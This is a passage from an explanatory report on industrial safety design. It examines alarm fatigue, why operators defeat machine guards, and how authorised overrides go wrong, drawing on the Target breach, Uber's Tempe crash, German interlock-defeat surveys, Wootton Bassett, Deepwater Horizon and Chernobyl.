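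IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, drew the lesson that a plant should have no more alarms than its control-room operator can effectively monitor, and that each alarm should have a documented response. It also recommended a critical high-level alarm on the drums that collect liquid in a flare system, which burns off a refinery's unwanted gas. The alarm should prompt staff to remove the liquid before the drum overfills. At Milford Haven, operators would have had to notice it among 275 other alarms.

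### Unheeded security alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. According to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, the thieves installed software on 30 November to move the stolen data out of the network. Target's detection system, made by the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert that day and another when the thieves updated the software around 2 December. A separate antivirus program flagged the same server.

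The thieves began taking the data out on 2 December, so Target's staff had about two days after the first alert to prevent the theft. They did not act on the alerts. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it.

People often cite the case as an example of alarm fatigue, but the evidence for that is indirect. The alert carried only a generic name, "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system was sounding often, but they did not establish how often it sounded. The evidence is somewhat better for Neiman Marcus, another retailer that thieves attacked, where staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms because they considered them false, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a news post that also relays reporting by Reuters and Bloomberg.

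FireEye's product could have deleted the thieves' software automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the product sometimes mistook legitimate data for an attack and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target thus avoided mistaken deletions, but its staff had to judge the same doubtful alerts by hand.

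### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

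| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | about 44 | The system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system predicted a collision and began a one-second pause in which it would not brake |
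| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second pause for emergencies, which they defined as situations that called for unusually hard or sudden braking. During the pause, the system could confirm the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. That worry was reasonable, because other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, and although such collisions have many causes, needless hard braking makes them more likely.

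After the pause, a second rule applied. If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it slowed gradually and alerted the operator. The car therefore did not brake hard in the most dangerous cases, even though doing so could have made the impact less severe.

The pause alone does not explain the death. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking immediately. With the full braking force that police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold. The system would have had to recognise the danger earlier to prevent the collision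 with any margin.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Early news stories, such as Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, reported only that automatic braking was disabled to reduce erratic behaviour. NTSB's final report distinguishes Volvo's system, which was off for technical reasons, from Uber's own emergency braking, which engineers had restricted because of false alarms.

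Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. This would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

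That left only the operator, who had to notice the pedestrian herself because the system did not alert her when the pause began. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had good reason to expect operators to be inattentive. People watch automation less carefully the more rarely it fails, and the operator in the crash had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Infrequent checks of in-car video had caught 18 Uber operators breaking the phone rules in under a year. The company still cut the crew from two people per car to one a few months before the crash. It relied on the operator to make up for the braking it had restricted, but didn't make sure that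 she could or would.

### Comparing the remedies

Removing alarms that need no action has the best measured support, mainly from hospitals. IChemE requires a documented response for each alarm, which gives designers a practical test. If nobody can write down what the operator should do, the signal belongs in a log. If an alarm passes this test, designers should not remove it just because every activation so far has been false, since it may guard against something that happens once in thirty years.

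Limits on the alarm rate address floods like the one at Milford Haven. EEMUA's widely used guidance suggests an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that upset limit. These limits come from engineering experience and studies of control rooms, not from trials that counted accidents. They can show that a system is overloaded, but not which alarms to remove. A manager can also meet them by raising thresholds until the monitor misses real events.

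Ranking alarms by urgency keeps them all but shows staff which to check first. In the example of a million cases, suppose a ranking rule puts 80 of the 99 real alarms and 100 of the false ones in the top class. Nearly half of the alarms in that class are real, so people have good reason to respond. The lower class holds 19 real alarms among more than 9,900, and staff will probably neglect it. Ranking therefore works much like a second, higher threshold, and the designer should count those 19 as likely misses. Ranking also needs informative labels. Target's alerts were marked urgent, but their generic name gave staff little reason to treat them differently from others.

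Automatic action doesn't depend on a tired or distracted person, and the Volvo simulations and track tests show how much this can help when time is short. But a false trip then causes disruption directly, and owners who find it too disruptive will restrict the function, as Uber did, or switch it off, as FireEye's customers did. One way to reduce the disruption is to set two thresholds, with a mild, reversible action at the first and a drastic one at the second. A car could ease off the accelerator before it has identified what is ahead, and a security system could quarantine a suspicious file before deleting it.

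Uber's changes after the crash show how a company can test whether a system can act automatically without too many false alarms. Uber shortened the one-second pause in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed the pause. It also let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car has more time to identify an object and needs less braking to avoid it, so Uber would have had to measure the false-alarm rate again at 45 mph.

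## Removing the operator's reasons to defeat the device

People defeat safeguards that work correctly as well as those that give false alarms. The interlock on a lathe may stop the spindle whenever someone opens the door, as designed, but a worker setting up the lathe might have to open the door twenty times a shift. The pedal that some Tangara drivers wedged was also in good working order.

An operator who defeats a safety device gains time or comfort every day, but the injury the device prevents may never happen. The designer therefore has to find out what the operator gains and remove as much of that gain as possible.

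### How common defeat is

The best-known figure comes from German metalworking. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports two surveys for the statutory accident insurers. In the first, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were managers and others from industry attending training courses. On average, respondents thought that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23% (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*).

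Together these make 37%, which is an expert estimate, though later writers often repeat it as if someone had measured it. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from the newsletter of Germany's commission for workplace safety and standardisation, says the study "has shown" it. The questionnaire, which the accident insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV has put online, asks what percentage is defeated "in your opinion", and nobody inspected a sample of machines to check the answers. Safety specialists who worked inside the companies put the figure at just under a third. The estimate could be too high, because inspectors may remember the worst factories best, or too low, because workers can hide a defeated guard before an inspection.

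A newer survey has the same limitation. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 39.6% in wood and metal processing. These figures are for machines, which often have several protective devices each, so comparing them with the 37% can't show whether the practice has declined. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

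In Britain, HSE commissioned research on computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal by following a program. According to HSE's summary of the report, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974), managers, supervisors and operators all considered defeating interlocks commonplace, "the norm". People did it while setting up the machine, proving a new program, removing swarf (metal cuttings) and deburring (taking off rough edges). HSE warns that the research was small and may not apply to the whole engineering industry. It describes what people in the sample regarded as normal and gives no national rate.

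### Which guards and which tasks

For the second German survey, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire, together with the operator where possible, whenever they found a defeated safeguard during a routine visit or heard about one from staff. The resulting sample of 202 machines shows how and why people defeat safeguards, but not how often, because every machine in it had a defeated safeguard and it probably includes too few cases that are hard to see, such as altered software.

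Movable guards with a position switch or guard locking accounted for 54% of the defeated safeguards, and fixed guards for 35%. Devices that work without contact, such as light curtains, which stop the machine when something breaks a beam, were rarely among them. Most people who defeated a safeguard tampered with the switch that senses whether the guard is closed. This took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases they didn't have to make or buy a tool or key.

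The machines were not especially old. Inspectors found that 58% dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets European requirements. (A later chapter of the study gives 75%, but half fits better with the machines' ages, since the mark became compulsory only in 1995.) A buyer therefore can't treat the mark as evidence that operators will leave the guards alone. The mark may still make a difference, but the study can't settle this because it doesn't say how many machines without a defeated safeguard carried it.

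Respondents to the short questionnaire most often associated defeating safety devices with clearing faults on the machine (45%) and setting it up (40%). The same tasks came first in DGUV's newer survey, at 63% and 52%, followed closely by repair. These jobs require a person to reach into the machine or watch it closely while it moves.

The detailed survey also found many defeated safeguards in ordinary automatic production, where operators should seldom need to intervene. This is partly because people leave a safeguard defeated after the task that prompted it. They could have restored it quickly in about 90% of cases, but in 69% they did not do so for automatic operation. In its 2021 guidance, DGUV therefore tells companies to take rare tasks seriously too, since a bypass made for one can become permanent.

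### Why operators defeat guards that work

On many machines, operators had no safe way to do the job. Apfeld and colleagues found that 60 of 100 machines with safeguards defeated in automatic operation had no safe provision for the manual work that production required. Among 82 machines with safeguards defeated in other modes, such as setting up, 63 had none. If a machine runs only with its door shut, an operator who has to adjust a moving part must either defeat the interlock or leave the work undone.

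The remaining machines had a safe method of working, but people avoided it. On CNC lathes and milling machines, the usual complaint was that the guard slowed the work. On machining centres, which combine several cutting operations, operators usually complained that the guard blocked their view. The researchers had some doubts about the second complaint, because coolant and flying chips obscure the workpiece even with the door open. Operators may have had several reasons and given the most respectable one. Designers should therefore watch the task being done as well as ask operators about it.

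Experience then makes the habit seem safe. Suppose an operator reaches into a machine 20 times a day, defeating the interlock saves 30 seconds each time, and each reach carries a one-in-100,000 chance of injury. In a year of 220 working days, the operator saves nearly 37 hours and runs a 4% risk of injury. Over 40 years the risk is 83%, but for most of that time the operator sees only the benefit. Inspectors in the German study rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine.

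Supervisors often know that operators defeat safeguards. In almost 60% of the detailed cases, respondents reported that the company tolerated it, and in 14% that the company expected it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's fitters had shown staff how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten the machine had arrived with the means to do so.

Defeating a guard also hides the design flaw from the people who could correct it. As long as operators can clear faults quickly by bypassing the interlock, nobody tells the company's buyer that the machine is awkward to use, and the buyer doesn't complain to the manufacturer, so the next model may well have the same guard. More than half of the operators in the German study had no say when their company bought a machine.

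### Rating the incentive before the machine is built

A designer can look for these reasons while the machine is still on paper. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, whose current edition dates from 2024, has an informative annex for the purpose. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, describe the version in the 2013 edition, which draws on a matrix from DGUV's research institute. The assessment runs as follows:

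1. List every task that people will do on the machine, including setting up, clearing faults, cleaning and maintenance, and note the operating mode for each.
2. Ask whether a person can do each task in that mode with the safeguard active. If not, the designer has to change the machine.
3. For the tasks that are possible, rate what the person would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as faster work, a better view, more precision or fewer interruptions.
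4. Redesign the machine or the safeguard where the gain is large. Where it is small, check whether a more practical safeguard exists.

A CNC lathe, for example, runs at full speed in automatic mode with the door shut. In setting mode the door may be open, but the spindle turns at no more than 50 revolutions per minute. That limit comes from a British prosecution described in *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards*, a report by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. The prosecuted company had disabled the interlocks, and the machine flung out pieces of metal, which the speed limit would have prevented.

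The speed limit in setting mode also shows why an operator might want to defeat the interlock. A modern tool cuts steel at around 200 metres a minute. On a bar 50 millimetres thick, this requires about 1,270 rpm, roughly 25 times what setting mode allows. Apfeld and colleagues found that lathe operators defeated the guard and used automatic mode to smooth parts with emery cloth and to touch the tool against the workpiece to fix its position, because the speeds in setting mode were too low. The ratings in the table are illustrative.

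| Task | What the lathe offers | Gain from defeating the interlock | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machining a batch of parts | Door shut, full speed | None | None needed |
| Touching the tool against the workpiece to fix its position | Door open, 50 rpm | Large, because the spindle is too slow for the task | A probe that finds the position with the door shut |
| Smoothing a part with emery cloth | Door open, 50 rpm | Large, for the same reason | A finishing tool inside the machine, so that nobody holds the cloth |
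| Watching the first run of a new program | Door shut, scratched window | Large, because the operator sees more | A tougher window or a camera |
| Clearing swarf | Door open, spindle stopped | Small for each stop, large if there are many | A conveyor that removes swarf, and a quicker restart |
| Changing a worn tool | Door open, spindle stopped | None | None needed |

Touching off and smoothing fail at the second step, so the designer has to change the machine. Raising the speed limit in setting mode would expose the operator to the flying metal that the limit is meant to prevent, even though it would be the simplest change. A large gain from defeating the device shows that the machine needs to change, but it doesn't justify letting people do the same task in the same way with less protection.

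Operators can watch a new program and clear swarf with the guard active, so a designer who checks only that a safe method exists could easily miss these tasks as reasons to defeat the guard. The trade news item *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* lists better windows and cameras among the remedies that RR974 suggests, and adds that both must withstand damage.

The designer should then rate the changed lathe again, because a new mode can create a new incentive. Some German operators asked for a mode that let them watch the cutting with the door open. If that mode were also faster, they would have a reason to use it for whole batches. Apfeld and colleagues recommend that no machine run faster with its safeguard disabled, and a designer can check every new mode against this rule.

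### The Quebec trial

A designer can only guess at the working conditions in the factory that buys the machine. Haghighi and her colleagues therefore developed a related tool for machines already in use. It lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, grouped under ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour, and company climate. The user marks each incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect, and the tool rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high.

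Five safety practitioners tried the tool on 18 machines in four Quebec plants, covering 37 activities. People were bypassing safeguards in 20 of the activities, more often in manual modes, and the most frequent incentives related to productivity. The practitioners answered "yes" to 82% of the questions about whether the tool was easy to use, useful and accurate.

This shows that a safety officer can do such an assessment and find it worthwhile. It does not show that the tool can predict bypassing, because the user first states whether people already bypass the safeguard, and that answer largely determines the rating. All 20 activities with a bypassed safeguard were rated significant or high, and the safeguards that nobody bypassed were all rated moderate or low. To test prediction, researchers would have to rate machines without that answer and check later which safeguards operators had bypassed.

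The published results also suggest that the number of incentives is a poor guide to whether people will bypass a safeguard. At one plant, practitioners listed 40 incentives to bypass a press's light curtain during preventive maintenance, but nobody was bypassing it. At another, they listed two for each of six jobs on coating and winding machines, and people bypassed the guard in all six. Some practitioners may tick boxes more freely than others. One strong reason, such as a guard that makes the job impossible, may also outweigh dozens of minor ones. A company that ranks its machines by counting incentives, as the Quebec researchers do to break ties between machines with equal ratings, should first check whether any single reason would be enough to make people bypass the guard.

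The case for removing incentives rests on what operators and safety experts report, and on the large number of machines that had no safe way to do the work. The trial did not measure whether bypassing fell afterwards, and the German surveys did not compare machines before and after a redesign.

### Redesign, harder-to-defeat hardware and discipline

KANBrief recommends that manufacturers first reduce the incentive to defeat a device, then make it harder to defeat, and then have the machine detect any defeat. This order seems sensible given the figures from the German study. If defeating an interlock takes 12 minutes and saves 10 minutes a day, the operator recovers the time on the second day. Some people in the study had spent as much as three hours, which they would recover after 18 working days at the same saving, and the interlock then stays defeated for years. If a redesign first cuts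 the saving to one minute a day, recovering three hours takes 180 working days, and few people would bother.

Hardware that is harder to defeat is therefore most useful once operators have little reason to defeat it. For example, a coded switch responds only to its own matching part on the guard. This would prevent people from holding the switch in its safe position with spare or detached parts, as they often did in the German study. Someone could still remove the guard altogether. In 11 of the 126 reports that described a method, people had taken off fixed guards, although these usually have several screws that are awkward to reach.

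A machine's controller can detect a defeated switch by checking whether its signals are consistent. If an operator has loaded 50 parts by hand and the door switch has registered no openings, somebody has probably defeated the switch. Detection can also reveal a poor design, but a company that uses it only to find culprits gives operators a reason to defeat the detector too.

The experts in DGUV's newer survey might not agree with KANBrief's order. Asked which measures do most to prevent defeating, 72% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, 67% a clear commitment by management, 54% safeguards that are harder to defeat, and 49% tougher action by management. Only 42% chose safeguards that are easier to work with. But most respondents were safety professionals in or around companies that use machines, and they have more influence over managers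 than over how manufacturers design machines. Intelligent safeguards also reduce the incentive to defeat them, because a camera that reacts only to a person in danger doesn't interrupt the rest of the work.

The same survey gives some idea of how much discipline could achieve. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where superiors tolerated it, compared with 22.9% where they did not. Even if tolerance caused the whole difference, ending it would reduce the share of machines with defeated safeguards by less than a third. The true effect may be smaller, since small companies were both more tolerant and more likely to have defeated safeguards, perhaps because they have older machines or less money to adapt them.

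Punishing operators can also make bypassing harder to detect. Most of them can restore the guard quickly before an inspection, and 30% in the German study sometimes concealed a fault and cleared it themselves. Discipline is fair when there is a workable safe method and the operator knows how to use it. It should then apply to supervisors too, because operators soon stop taking a rule seriously if supervisors ignore it whenever production falls behind. If there is no workable method, operators must choose between being punished for breaking the rule and failing to do the job.

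In Germany, DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* states that a machine counts as unsafe if operators have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards, and that companies must not operate it. The company can have the machine modified or move the troublesome task elsewhere. Some maintenance and fault-finding will still require temporarily suspending a safeguard. For these tasks, the company needs an authorised procedure that is quicker and easier than an improvised bypass.

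## Controlling authorised overrides

Some jobs are impossible while a tripwire is active. A compressor with a trip for low oil pressure could never start, because there is no oil pressure until its pump turns. A technician who tests a high-pressure trip by feeding it a false reading would shut down the plant. When only a sensor is broken, a fail-safe design still halts production until somebody replaces it. Designers therefore build in overrides for start-up, maintenance and faulty sensors. Unlike the tape and spare keys that operators use to defeat interlocks, an override has management's approval and takes a second to apply.

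Overrides, like the makeshift bypasses in German factories, tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. Cancelling one brings no visible benefit and may stop the plant again if the sensor is still faulty. The next shift may not know the override exists. After a few weeks without incident, it seems harmless, and people start to use it for weaker reasons.

### What an override costs

Overriding a trip for five days a year leaves the hazard unguarded 1.4% of the time. A good automatic trip might fail on only one demand in a thousand, or 0.1%. Including the override raises the chance that the trip won't act on a demand to about 1.5%, fifteen times as high. The table assumes a trip this reliable and an average of one demand a year, arriving at random.

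| Time in override each year | Chance that a demand finds no protection | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 8 hours | 0.19% | 520 years |
| 5 days | 1.5% | 68 years |
| 30 days | 8.3% | 12 years |
| All year | 100% | 1 year |

A trip ten times as reliable would raise the average time between accidents at the plant in the third row only from 68 years to 72. Posting someone to watch the gauge during those five days would raise it to about 420 years, even if that person missed one demand in ten.

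Demands can be more frequent while a trip is overridden, because people override trips during start-ups and repairs, when levels and pressures are least steady. If demands come ten times as often during the five days, about 12% of all demands arrive while the trip is off. There may be none during that time if the plant is empty and cold. Hours in override are therefore only a rough guide to the risk, and whoever approves an override also needs to know what the plant will be doing.

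### The isolated brakes at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train from Bristol to Southend passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction and stopped across the junction. Another passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. Nobody was hurt. The fullest account is the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), which combines the crew's evidence with the train's data recorder.

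The locomotive, Tangmere, dates from 1947 but had two modern protections. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn as the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and before some speed restrictions. On Tangmere, the brakes came on if the driver didn't press a button within 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes without waiting for the driver to respond if the train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

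Both systems applied the brakes through the same valve. Behind the driver's seat, near the floor, was a tap called the AWS isolating cock. Opening it locked the valve, so that neither system could apply the brakes. The crew opened it shortly before the junction:

1. At 59 mph the train passed the track magnet for a temporary speed restriction, and the horn sounded. The driver had his head out of the side window because steam and smoke obscured his view through the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to respond, and the brakes came on.
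2. The rules required him to stop the train and call the signaller. Instead, he signalled to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The automatic braking lasted about 12 seconds and took 8 mph off the train's speed.
3. During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, which meant that the next signal might be red. The driver pressed the button within half a second but thought there had been only one warning. He did not see the yellow signal.
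4. About 350 metres before the red signal, the train passed a TPWS speed sensor set at 45 mph while travelling at 53 mph. TPWS called for the brakes, but the locked valve prevented them from coming on.
5. The driver saw the red signal and braked fully, at most 230 metres before it. The train stopped about 550 metres beyond it.

Working TPWS would have stopped the steam train before it reached the other train's line. Steam trains brake gently, and the investigators calculated that this one would still have overrun the signal by about 420 metres, but the other line joined the junction about 470 metres beyond the signal. The override removed that margin, and only the timing of the two trains prevented a possible collision.

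### How the override became routine

The isolating cock was meant for when AWS developed a fault or another locomotive had to haul Tangmere. The crew could first close a separate shut-down cock, which switched off the warnings and applied the brakes, and then open the isolating cock to release the brakes. If they followed that order, they could tell from the dead displays that the protection was off. When the crew used the isolating cock alone, the horn and lights kept working although the brakes no longer responded to the warnings. Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that opening the cock also disabled TPWS. The separate isolation switch for TPWS was narrower, because it left AWS working.

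The crew also had a reason to use it. The horn was designed to produce 90 to 95 decibels, but the Rail Accident Investigation Branch measured up to 91 decibels of background noise in the cab of another steam locomotive. Rail industry guidance recommends that alarms be at least 15 decibels louder than the background. An orange light flashed with the horn, but it could blend into the glow from the open firebox, and a driver leaning out of the window could miss it. A driver doing his job properly could therefore miss a warning, and the brakes would then come on. Because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again, obeying the rules could delay other trains.

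Crew members had already opened the cock twice that day at a depot in Bristol. Some witnesses denied that this had become accepted practice, and the others' estimates of how often it happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. The operator, West Coast Railways, could supply recorder data for only three earlier days of main-line running. On two of those days, someone had used the cock to cancel braking while the locomotive was in passenger service. Nobody knew why the company had downloaded the data for those three days, so the days may not be typical. The investigators concluded from the data and the testimony that the practice was almost certainly accepted among some crews.

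The cock's position behind the driver's seat had been approved on assumptions that no longer held. The firm that certified the installation in 2003 noted that an inspector normally rode on steam locomotives and that a wire seal secured the cock. The standard required only that the driver be unable to reach the device from the driving position, and probably did not allow for a fireman who could cross the cab. By 2015 West Coast Railways no longer put an inspector on every steam train. Staff routinely removed the seals, and nobody recorded their numbers or investigated why they were missing. Most of the other crew members familiar with the locomotive said they had never seen a seal on the cock.

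The data recorder should have revealed the practice, but the channel that monitored the cock had not worked for more than ten months. Investigators could detect some uses of the cock from other channels, which showed the brakes releasing while an AWS brake demand was still active. West Coast Railways could have done the same, but it looked at recorder data only after incidents.

After the incident, the company began recording seal numbers, requiring crews to report any removal immediately, and checking each driver's recorder data at least once a year. An annual check can easily miss a driver who uses the cock only occasionally. If each check covers one day, it has only a one-in-fifty chance of catching a driver who uses the cock on one working day in fifty.

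In October 2015, near Doncaster, a fireman on another of the company's locomotives cancelled a TPWS brake application by switching the equipment off and on again. The driver was talking to the signaller and had his back to the controls. The fireman said he knew it was wrong but wanted to save time. The following month, Britain's rail regulator stopped the company's steam trains until the locomotives had an effective way to prevent such interference. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's later *Recommendation(s) Status* list marks all five recommendations from the Wootton Bassett investigation as implemented, but it relies on what the organisations told the regulator, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of the trains.

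### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been "inhibited". The system still monitored for fire and gas, but its sound and light alarms were off, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). Williams testified that this had gone on for a year, PBS reported. He said managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning", according to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010).

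The rig's owner, Transocean, denied that the setting was an oversight or a matter of convenience. It said in a statement carried by Fox News that the rig's hundreds of individual alarms were in good condition and "not bypassed", and that a person on the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions required. It added that too many false alarms could themselves be dangerous. The company also supplied statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Williams had already sued Transocean, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

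The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) supports parts of both accounts. According to the report, the general alarm was manual by design, as Transocean said, but some gas detectors were bypassed or out of order, contrary to the company's statement. Williams also testified that the crew routinely inhibited certain detectors, so that they showed gas on the control panel without sounding an alarm.

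gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends that practice, pointing out that smoke in a welding shop or steam from a shower can set off a detector, and that the bridge crew still see the alarm on their panel. The argument is sound if the bridge crew know how to respond. On the night of the explosion they received several gas alarms, but nobody shut down the engines, and nobody sounded the general alarm after the first two detectors activated, although procedure required it. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had neither training nor procedures on when to shut down the engines. Doing so immediately might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms. By silencing detectors elsewhere, the rig's managers had made the bridge crew the substitute safeguard without preparing them for that role.

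Another override on the rig is harder to defend. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had bypassed an automatic system meant to cut electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed, before gas could reach a source of ignition. Williams said a supervisor had told him that the system had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. Investigators could not establish exactly where the gas ignited, so it is unclear whether this bypass contributed to the deaths.

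### The disabled protections at Chernobyl

Later evidence changed much of the common account of Chernobyl, in which operators caused the disaster by switching off safety systems. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. That year the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, relied on Soviet accounts and put most of the blame on the operators. Its revised report, *INSAG-7* (1992), drew on new Soviet evidence and gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

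| Protection | First account | *INSAG-7* |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling, isolated for about 11 hours | Operators broke the rules | The chief engineer could permit this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop, blocked for the test | Operators broke the rules, and the trip would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed this at low power, and the trip might not have saved the reactor |
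| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Operators broke the rules | Operators broke the rules, but no automatic trip enforced the limit and nobody had explained its importance for safety |

The emergency shutdown system was still active, but it was itself dangerous. With most of the rods withdrawn, inserting them all at once could briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core, because graphite sections attached to the rods displaced water there. The most important protection was therefore the written limit that required operators to keep enough rods in the core to limit this effect. The operators did not know that this limit was vital.

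Lessons about overrides are hard to draw from Chernobyl because a list of the protections that were off on the day does not show which of them mattered. A permitted override is also not necessarily safe. INSAG criticised the plant for running at half power for hours with its emergency cooling isolated, even though the isolation had been permitted. The electricity grid's controller had asked for a delay to the test, and the cooling stayed off while the plant waited. An expiry time on the permission would have forced someone to decide whether it still applied.

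### Normalisation of deviance and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how exceptions become normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. From 1981, engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They analysed the damage after each flight, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and came to accept as normal what they had once regarded as a fault. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

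People now use "normalisation of deviance" for almost any habitual rule-breaking, but Vaughan stressed that the engineers had followed NASA's procedures. The driver at Wootton Bassett, by contrast, knew that the rules required him to stop. These two problems need different remedies. An inspector in the cab might deter a crew from breaking a rule, but inspection can do little when a committee keeps relaxing the rule itself. Before relaxing a limit, the committee should write down what evidence would make it restore the old one. AI developers should do the same when they revise their safety commitments.

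Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold and managers overruled them, so the risk had not come to seem normal to everyone. If Williams's testimony is right that supervisors reprimanded him when he raised his concerns, Deepwater Horizon fits Perrow's view better than Vaughan's. At Wootton Bassett, the crew shared the habit and the wish to avoid delays, so nobody had to overrule an objector.

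Another objection is that organisations tolerate many small departures from their rules, and most never lead to an accident. After a disaster, it is easy to pick out the few that did and describe them as a steady slide. Unless someone can recognise the slide beforehand, the idea explains accidents but does not help prevent them.

Designers can partly meet this objection by watching for rising hours in override, repeated renewals and overrides with no recorded reason, all of which are visible before an accident happens. These signs are more informative than the absence of harm, because even 100 uses without an accident can't rule out a 3% risk of an accident per use.

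### Rules for an override

Suppose the level sensor on a solvent tank becomes erratic, and the overflow trip keeps stopping the filling pump although the tank is half empty. The site needs to go on filling the tank until a technician can replace the sensor. An acceptable override might look like this:

| Rule | Application to the tank |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | It suspends only the trip from this sensor, and the pump's other trips stay active |
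| Expiry | It ends at 6 p.m. the same day, when the trip becomes active again |
| Visible status | A lamp flashes beside the pump controls, and the shift handover sheet lists the override |
| Independent approval | A safety engineer who is not responsible for the day's output approves it |
| Substitute safeguard | An operator with no other task watches a separate gauge and has a stop button |
| A log that someone reads | It records the reason and the times, and a manager reviews it every week |

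The site should test which protections an override disables instead of relying on its label. With the override on, a technician can trigger each of the other protections in turn and check that the pump still stops. A similar depot test on Tangmere, with the isolating cock open, would have shown that TPWS could no longer apply the brakes.

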